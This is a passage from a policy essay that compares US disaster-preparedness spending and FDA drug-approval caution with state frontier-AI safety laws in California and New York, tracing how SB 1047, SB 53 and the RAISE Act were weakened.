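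|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 22% |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 12% |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3% |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 4% |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1% |

These figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew after the attacks of September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism. Including them raises the 2004 share to 5%.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the effect of spending on votes with a regression that compares each county with itself over time. It removes whatever affected all counties in the same election, such as the national economy, and controls for disaster damage and the president's party's share of the county's vote four years earlier. They could then see whether that party did better where spending had risen more than elsewhere.

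Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, it would win less than a sixth of the votes that an equal increase in relief does. Presidents seem to have understood this. A county received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point it had given the president's party at the previous election, but that vote share made no significant difference to its preparedness money.

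### What a dollar of preparedness saves

A second regression estimates how preparedness affects later damage. It has to account for earlier damage, because counties often prepare after an unusually bad disaster and would probably suffer less damage in the following years even if they hadn't prepared. Healy and Malhotra found that increasing preparedness by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.

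Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase costs $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the resulting 0.105% reduction saves $49.4 million. Each extra dollar spent on preparedness therefore saves $7.37 within a single cycle.

A levee continues to prevent damage after that, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% and depreciation of 6% a year. Over four years these reduce the value of the saving to 0.677 of what it was, so the total is

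$7.37 × (0.677 + 0.677² + 0.677³ + …) ≈ $15

The estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27 saved for each dollar spent, and even the bottom of that range is a good return. The figure is an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if the government had already done the most urgent work. But the estimate may also understate the benefit, because it leaves out deaths and injuries.

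In the three years before the 2000 election, spending another dollar per person on preparedness would have cost $291 million and, at the average return, produced a net gain of about $4.07 billion. If the additional projects had returned only a third as much as the earlier ones, the gain would still have been more than $1 billion. These estimates cover only one small step toward the best available policy, so the whole gap may be larger. Healy and Malhotra don't claim to know the best mix of relief and preparedness, and they don't consider relief wasteful. But relief may also lead people who expect it to take fewer precautions, which is the time inconsistency problem in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

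### Are voters short-sighted?

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic because they reward disaster relief but ignore preparedness. Their tests found little support for the usual explanations. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the year before an election should have mattered more than spending over the previous three years, but the effects were similar. If voters ignored preparedness because they couldn't tell which president had paid for it, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they rewarded neither these projects nor the largest ones.

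The evidence did support the explanation that votes depend on who receives the money. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to recipients such as farmers and households, not when it went to whole communities, for example as debris removal. Since 99.6% of preparedness spending also went to communities, comparing relief with preparedness largely means comparing direct payments with public services. Voters ignored public services as much after a disaster as before one. The election results are therefore explained at least as well by voters rewarding cash as by voters neglecting the future.

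Election results also can't show what people want, because voters can't reward spending they have never heard of. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treated this as a sign of limited support, but it is far above the government's share, which they put at about 3% between 1985 and 2010. Someone without an opinion might also choose an even split, so the result is weak evidence either way.

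Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had experienced disasters gave no more to preparedness than anyone else. This held whether they measured experience by respondents' own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. The most patient third of respondents gave only about $2 million more than the least patient third. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave only about $5 million more than people who hadn't read it. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from 63 to 68 on a 100-point scale.

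In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid-19 had receded, gave similar results. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

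People give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with about 75% of all referendums that legislatures put to them. The difference means little with so few cases, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Still, voters were at least as willing to pay for preparedness as for the other measures legislatures proposed.

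These results are compatible with the county data, because most voters in the elections Healy and Malhotra studied probably knew little about preparedness spending, whereas people learn about it from a survey or a ballot paper.

### Voters, politicians or visibility

Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Even so, legislators can be right that preparedness wins no votes if voters never hear about it.

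The remedy depends on the cause. If voters underestimate how well prevention works, the government can publish estimates of how much prevention saves. The Katrina experiment suggests this would help only a little.

If politicians misjudge voters, showing them survey results may be enough and would cost almost nothing. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, said that officials are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on prevention. He added that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of why it is needed, though these conditions are hard for an American legislature to meet.

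If voters would reward prevention but never see it, politicians need to make it visible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried something like this in the late 1990s with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in participating counties rose 1.9 points relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

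The evidence fits the visibility explanation best, because voters did reward prevention when someone told them about it. But publicity can distort policy by favouring precautions that people notice over ones that work. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after September 2001 may be an example. And publicity won't win votes for a president if people think preparedness is someone else's job. In *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, Wehde and Nowlin found that residents of the south Atlantic and Gulf coasts assigned governments only limited responsibility for preparing for hurricanes.

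### The three questions

**What did the best assessment of the time recommend?** Officials couldn't have used the $15 estimate, which appeared in 2009, but they had other reasons to prepare. In 1995 FEMA began to fund precautions in communities that had not yet had a disaster. In New Orleans, the federal government expanded its work on the levees after a hurricane in 1965 and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck. More recent estimates put the return on preparedness at $4 to $15 for each dollar, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

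The reasons for weakening preparedness mainly concerned competing goals, rather than the risk or the policy's design. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because critics of the response to earlier disasters had focused on failures to help victims. After 2001, terrorism took priority. Relief and counterterrorism were both worthwhile goals, but neither required a cut in preparedness. The cut between the 2000 and 2004 cycles freed only about $1 per person, while relief spending rose by $34.

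New evidence doesn't fully explain the change. The attacks of 2001 were new evidence about terrorism, but they didn't make floods less dangerous. Damage in the three years before the 2004 election was $32.4 billion, three times as much as before the 1988 election. When spending on prevention did rise, it was often because a risk got more attention, not because people had learned more about it. Experts had called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006, 64% of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control.

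That attention faded quickly even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters considered flood protection the top concern, though the difference in the questions may explain part of the fall.

On these answers, the United States probably spent too little on preparedness, and it did so without an organised industry pushing for that result.

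### Which features carry over to AI

Successful prevention is at least as hard to see in AI. If a test leads a company to fix a dangerous model before release, the public sees the same harmless model it would have seen if there had never been a danger. The benefits may also come years after the politicians who funded the work have left office. Among AI safety measures, public testing bodies such as CAISI are the most like flood control, because taxpayers fund them and the testing itself costs industry little. Politicians might therefore underfund these bodies even if no company lobbied against them.

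However, AI has no record of losses comparable to the one behind the $15 estimate, which rests on more than 9,000 observations of damage by county and election cycle. Voters would therefore find it harder to tell a useful precaution from a wasteful one. They would also be harder to persuade, since Anderson and colleagues found that information about past disaster losses can increase support for preparedness. Smaller AI incidents can provide some of this information, but only if people accept them as a guide to much larger harms.

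Disaster preparedness and AI audits also differ in who pays for them. Taxpayers each pay a dollar or two for disaster preparedness, and construction firms gain from the work, whereas a few companies would bear most of the cost of an AI audit requirement. A politician who neglects flood control only passes up a benefit that voters wouldn't have noticed, but one who supports AI audits may also make powerful enemies. Other things being equal, this should make the policy gap larger for AI rules than for levees.

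## Drug approval: a regulator that can be too cautious

The United States probably spends too little on preventing floods, but it may require too much evidence before a new drug can be sold. Economists have argued for more than fifty years that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, is too cautious. If they are right, governments don't always neglect safety when it conflicts with other goals, and a theory of why they weaken AI rules also has to explain why they kept drug rules strict.

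### Two kinds of error

The FDA can cause deaths by approving a drug that is useless or harmful, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. When a patient dies of a side effect, the victim can be identified and the family can talk to reporters. When patients die of their disease while a good drug waits for approval, nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, describes the patients it would have saved as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

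Suppose approving a drug a year early would save 1,000 lives but carries a 10% chance of a side effect that kills 2,000 people. Early approval would save a net 800 lives on average. An official will still wait if the public would blame them for the 2,000 deaths but never thank them for the 1,000 lives saved.

Frances Kelsey, the best-known official in the FDA's history, became famous for withholding approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a medal for keeping it off the American market. Some Americans took it anyway, because companies could hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision. According to David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), about 20,000 patients received thalidomide this way, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it early in pregnancy.

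Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962. Until then, a company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe and could sell it if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, initially 60 days. The amendments removed the time limit, put human trials under FDA supervision and required companies to prove that a drug worked. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which the FDA had blocked under the old law. Applications became much longer. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic ten years later.

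### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman (1973) asked in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* whether patients had gained from the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not previously on the market) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The law might not have caused this, since the number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman therefore built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years up to 1962. The model explained the earlier fall and predicted a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year, but the actual number averaged 25 fewer than predicted. A comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States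 introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Fewer new drugs would be beneficial if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman used the prices and market shares of new drugs before and after the amendments to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they did pay. One year's new drugs produced a surplus of about $52 million a year before the amendments and $10 million a year afterwards. If the $42 million difference is a permanent annual loss, its present value at a 10% discount rate is $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

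That figure depends on the assumption that doctors had judged the older drugs correctly. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales should have dropped as doctors gained experience, but they hardly did. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. Hospitals, whose expert committees chose drugs more carefully, bought fewer of these drugs at first but had nearly caught up with other buyers by the fourth year. Peltzman suggested that the committees may have been cautious because one wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity.

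He also checked his result against the American Medical Association's evaluations, which cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the reduction in spending on such drugs was worth no more than $139 million a year, and only $56 million once he allowed for their falling sales. He weighed this against a surplus loss of $300 million to $400 million and another $50 million from weaker price competition. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

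The argument's weakest assumption is that doctors learn what works by prescribing it. Seidman points out that they generally can't learn much without large controlled experiments, because many patients recover or decline regardless of what they take. Steady sales may therefore show only that doctors kept believing the same claims. Peltzman's main estimates also cover only new chemical entities, so they omit combinations of existing drugs, which the medical association especially criticized. Using a review by the National Academy of Sciences, the FDA reassessed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Wasted spending on ineffective drugs was probably larger than Peltzman thought.

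His estimate also leaves out drug safety. He addressed safety in separate work and concluded that including it made the law look worse, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. There is fairly strong evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that they left patients worse off on balance.

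### An error rate for each disease

Peltzman judged the whole law, but a regulator also has to decide how much evidence to demand for each drug. The FDA's usual standard is that an ineffective drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates the standard that would minimise expected harm to patients.

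They scored each disease from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death, using American data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. This score is the harm of withholding a drug that works. The harm of approving a useless one is the average damage from medical side effects, which they put at 0.07 for every disease. If p is the probability that the drug works once the trial results are in, approval does less expected harm than rejection when

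p × severity > (1 − p) × 0.07

This holds for pancreatic cancer if p is above 9%, but for prostate cancer only if p is above 58%. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all drugs that enter a trial are effective. They then found the combination of trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. A larger trial leads to fewer mistakes but delays a good drug for everyone. The table shows the results for seven of their 25 diseases.

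| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 13% | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

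Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) found that the FDA's 2.5% limit on the chance of a trial passing an ineffective drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied and too loose for the other five: diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The final version of their paper puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

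The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients on the drug and 1,027 on a placebo or an existing treatment. If companies tested 200 drugs in such trials and 100 of them worked, the FDA would approve two or three useless drugs and reject 19 good ones under its usual standard. Each useless drug approved counts as 0.07 units of harm and each good drug rejected as 0.71, so the total harm would be about 14. If the FDA instead accepted a 27.9% chance of approving any given useless drug, it would approve 28 of them but reject only one good drug. Patients would take many more drugs that do nothing, but the total harm would fall to about 3.

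The best error rate for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the share of candidate drugs that work. If 60% work instead of 50%, it rises to 51.2%. The same formula gives about 7% if 20% work and about 4% if 10% do. At those lower shares, the usual standard would still be too strict for pancreatic cancer, but by much less than under the 50% assumption. A looser standard might itself lower the share, because companies would have more reason to test doubtful drugs.

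The FDA could improve on the 50% assumption by using evidence from earlier studies, and it has begun to take an interest in such methods. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's decision to describe a starting probability as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief. The FDA has also traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts, so the actual standard may be too strict even for prostate cancer.

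### Why the agency was cautious, and what made it faster

Peltzman ended by puzzling over why nobody was pressing to repeal the amendments, which seemed to hurt consumers without enriching drug companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, attributes the FDA's caution to fear of blame for the failings of products it has approved. Daniel Carpenter gave a fuller account in *Reputation and Power* (2010), arguing that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and patients. Approving a bad drug damages that reputation, and withdrawing the drug later doesn't repair it, while waiting lets the agency learn more. On this account, the FDA can be stricter than either companies or patients want, which a captured agency would not be.

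Carpenter's theory also predicts that the FDA will hurry when delay threatens its reputation too. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, he found that the agency approved drugs faster if the disease had a rich patient organisation or received more media coverage. AIDS is the clearest example. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. They were young, organised and often dying, and they made the victims of delay visible to the public.

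In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it completes further trials. That year Congress also let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Companies negotiate these terms with the FDA every five years. Review times roughly halved within a decade.

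Faster review seems to have reduced safety only slightly overall. In a 2008 study cited by Mulligan (2022), Tomas Philipson and his co-authors found that the 1992 reforms greatly benefited consumers. They estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took at most 56,000. According to Congress's audit office, the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1% to 3.5%.

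The deadlines did more damage than the extra staff. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA economists disputed the data, but Carpenter found the pattern again in a larger study in 2012. Many drugs given accelerated approval also turn out not to help. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way, and after more than five years further trials had confirmed a benefit for only 43%. In 2021 the agency gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that patient groups wanted, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. Pressure from patients and firms can move the FDA toward the best policy, but it can evidently also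 make the agency less cautious than that policy requires.

### The three questions

Congress passed the 1962 law without guidance from an independent study of its costs and benefits. Later assessments disagree about the law as a whole, but they support requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, since so many older products turned out not to. They also support basing the proof required on how deadly the disease is. For the most lethal diseases, the FDA was probably more cautious than the best available policy would have been.

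The government loosened the rules in 1992 mainly because patients were dying because of delays. The change also served a competing goal, since companies wanted earlier revenue. The Philipson study suggests that the change was mostly an improvement.

New evidence played a smaller part than one might hope. Peltzman's estimates were almost twenty years old by 1992, and Seidman describes their reception among policymakers as "exceedingly chilly". The AIDS epidemic did provide new evidence about the harm from waiting, but officials acted on it only after patients organised. In 1962 the thalidomide scandal had revealed weaknesses in the supervision of trials, and Congress used the occasion to pass a law that covered much more than that.

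### When caution wins

Officials have a reason to be overcautious if a product needs their approval before sale and the public blames them when an approved product does harm. The FDA behaves very differently when a product doesn't need its approval. Under a 1994 law, American companies can sell dietary supplements without showing the FDA that they are safe or effective, and the agency must prove a danger before it can remove one. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997 but didn't ban it until 2004, after reports had linked it to more than 100 deaths.

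AI is regulated more like supplements than drugs. Most governments let developers release a model without asking permission, although China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment first. Where no permission is needed, officials have to justify stopping a release but don't have to approve one, so the public will mainly blame the company if a model does harm. The FDA's record therefore gives little reason to expect today's AI regulators to be too strict.

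Drug approval gives opponents of AI licensing a serious argument. An agency that had to approve each model would take the blame for any disaster, but hardly anyone would notice the discoveries or cheaper services that a delay had prevented, so its staff would keep asking for more tests. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug amendments delayed new drugs by at least two years and doubled the cost of developing them. A leading AI model is often obsolete sooner than that, so a similar delay could amount to a ban, and only the largest companies could afford the process. The agency could also never be sure it had tested enough, because no AI evaluation yields an error rate as well defined as that of a drug trial.

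The best reply is that the harm from a wrong approval may be much larger for AI. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes a useless drug bears most of the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model could injure people who never chose to use it. For pancreatic cancer, approving a useless drug does a tenth as much harm as rejecting a good one. If approving a dangerous model were instead 50 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, the rule that gave 9% for pancreatic cancer would require the agency to wait until it was 98% sure the model was safe. For a model that adds little to those already on sale, the likely harm is small and the same rule favours quick approval. The argument from the FDA's delays is therefore much stronger against requiring licences for all AI models than against requiring them for a few of the most capable.

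An AI law could also copy the pre-1962 procedure, under which a company could market a drug unless the agency objected in time. Officials would then have to justify any delay. But Carpenter's findings on deadlines suggest that they would approve some models with little scrutiny in the last weeks before the deadline. If the developer had published such a model's weights, nobody could withdraw it as the FDA withdraws a drug.

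## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

No American state requires developers to get permission before they release an AI model. California came closest in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have made it illegal to release a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, though developers still wouldn't have needed permission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since built on it. All three states regulate the same few companies for the same dangers, so it is fairly easy to see which provisions lasted.

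### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. It dealt only with extreme harms, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training and keep the ability to shut the model down. It also required them to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. A new state board would oversee developers, and if a model caused serious harm, the attorney general could sue for penalties that rose with the cost of training.

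Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 by removing criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, instead of "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the board replaced a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have enforced the rules. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, had asked for several of these changes. Its chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

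Most of the industry still opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator argued that liability would stifle small companies. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when customers misused their products. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill too. Its supporters included the advocacy groups that sponsored it, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August by majorities of about three to one.

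### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on computing power and cost would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could leave the public feeling safer than it was. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Both complaints are reasonable, because computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, makes the related argument that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models.

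SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same faults. It also starts at 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it misses more small developers than SB 1047 would have. It doesn't distinguish between critical and trivial uses either. If SB 1047's choice of targets had been the decisive problem, SB 53 would probably have had different ones.

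Newsom's other objection was that the bill was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He then asked a group of experts to study the question, which no expert commission had yet done for California. Advocates of waiting recommend this approach of postponing a rule while gathering evidence. It délayed regulation by about a year, because SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

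In his veto message, Newsom also raised a competing goal, warning against curtailing innovation and noting at the start that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Michigan Public (2024) described the veto as partly a decision not to burden those companies in a global race. Newsom gave no estimate of what the bill would cost them or how many might leave. Wiener had already responded to the threat of companies leaving by pointing out that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

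### What the experts recommended

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the group was not stacked in favour of regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, set out an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would design and publish their own safety practices, and outsiders would check the results. The report recommended third-party assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and whistleblower protection that covered contractors. It did not endorse or reject any particular bill.

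SB 53 was a shorter bill about whistleblowers and public computing until Wiener rewrote it to follow this advice. He also gave up making developers liable for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes his summary of the change, "No liability". The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the one he signed.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Result |
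|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy; the attorney general may see the full text | Write it, follow it and publish it; the state has no right to see what the company redacts | Narrowed |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Publish a risk assessment before release | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty | Dropped |
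| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Disclose whether outsiders took part in assessments | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Narrowed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public | Narrowed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees responsible for managing safety risks | Narrowed |
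| Oversight board | New state board | None; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | Plan for one | Plan for one | Kept |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is the source for the incident-report deadlines. One duty in SB 53 has some force. The law requires a company to follow the plan it writes, but the company decides what to promise in it.

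The maximum fine of $1 million may also be too small to make a developer follow its own published plan. A developer with $1 billion in annual sales takes in about $19 million a week. If following the plan would delay a release by a week and lose those sales, the developer would be $18 million better off breaking the plan and paying the fine. But a developer caught breaking its plan may also lose customers and will find it harder to defend itself if someone it has injured sues for negligence, so its incentive to comply is stronger than the fine alone. The San Francisco Public Press divides the $1 million by the 50 casualties that define a catastrophe and gets $20,000 a life. This figure is misleading because the fine punishes a breach of the law's own duties and does not replace compensation for victims.

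### The last weeks of the session

Several of these provisions were still in SB 53 in the summer of 2025. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement for yearly audits of whether companies followed their own plans. There were few qualified AI auditors, so the committee gave the industry until 2030 to train more. The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private whether hundreds of bills advance. The committee passed a weaker version on 29 August, and amendments on 5 September weakened it further.

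According to the San Francisco Public Press, the audits were dropped in these weeks and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The July version would have required a company to report any theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The September amendments required a report only if someone died or was injured. Someone who has stolen the weights can train away the model's safeguards, so the final text requires a report only when it is too late for the authorities to prevent the harm.

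The whistleblower terms changed in the same days. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes how the bill first covered all employees and contractors, then only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal, or a contractor who does the same. The article's comparison table overstates the problem by suggesting that nobody is protected when speaking up before harm occurs. According to the article's own text, a covered employee can warn of a coming catastrophe. An older California law also protects any employee who reports that an employer has broken the law, including SB 53.

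Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on the risk to their reputations and trade secrets. He thought some narrowing was fair because, among thousands of protected insiders, some might abuse the protection. That is a real risk of a broad rule, but the legislature could have dealt with it by protecting only reports to the attorney general, which would not expose trade secrets to the public. Wiener's spokesman said the late changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office said it was unable to say who had written which change.

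The late amendments partly meet Carpenter's test for regulatory capture. The test requires an account of the public interest, which the working group's report provides, and the amendments moved away from that account on both audits and whistleblowers. Gandhi's statement and the companies' letters show that the industry wanted weaker whistleblower terms. It is less certain that the industry caused the change, since the governor's office took part in the same talks and may have had its own views. There is less evidence about the audits. Even a complete record would show at most weak capture, because the public is still better off with SB 53 than without it.

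The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a lack of votes in the legislature did not prevent a stronger bill. But California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years, and Newsom had already vetoed one bill on the subject.

### New York

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the act as barring the release of models that posed certain risks, which made it closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The bill gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, including one that hurt nobody but showed an increased risk of serious harm. State officials could read most of what a company redacted from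 its published plan, and repeat offenders faced fines of up to $30 million. The sponsors had already dropped mandatory audits, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says met fierce opposition.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, lobbied her to bring the act into line with SB 53. She sent legislators a draft that *City & State New York* reported replaced the whole bill with California's text almost word for word. The sponsors resisted. Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the San Francisco Public Press reported at the time that the act's stronger provisions had survived.

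Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). They removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are a tenth of the original amounts, the same proportional cut that California had made. The amended act still differs from California's law. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, where California usually allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising powerful companies. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

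The R Street Institute put even this version of the RAISE Act on its "Terrible Ten" list of state AI measures, and complained of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. In September 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) had argued on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress and lets states police harmful uses within their borders. In their view, Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to pass sweeping laws of their own. This argument is weaker against duties that cost a company about the same whether one state or ten impose them than against rules that would force it to redesign its models for each state. Legislators therefore have a legitimate reason to copy other states' laws, apart from any lobbying.

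### Illinois and the return of audits

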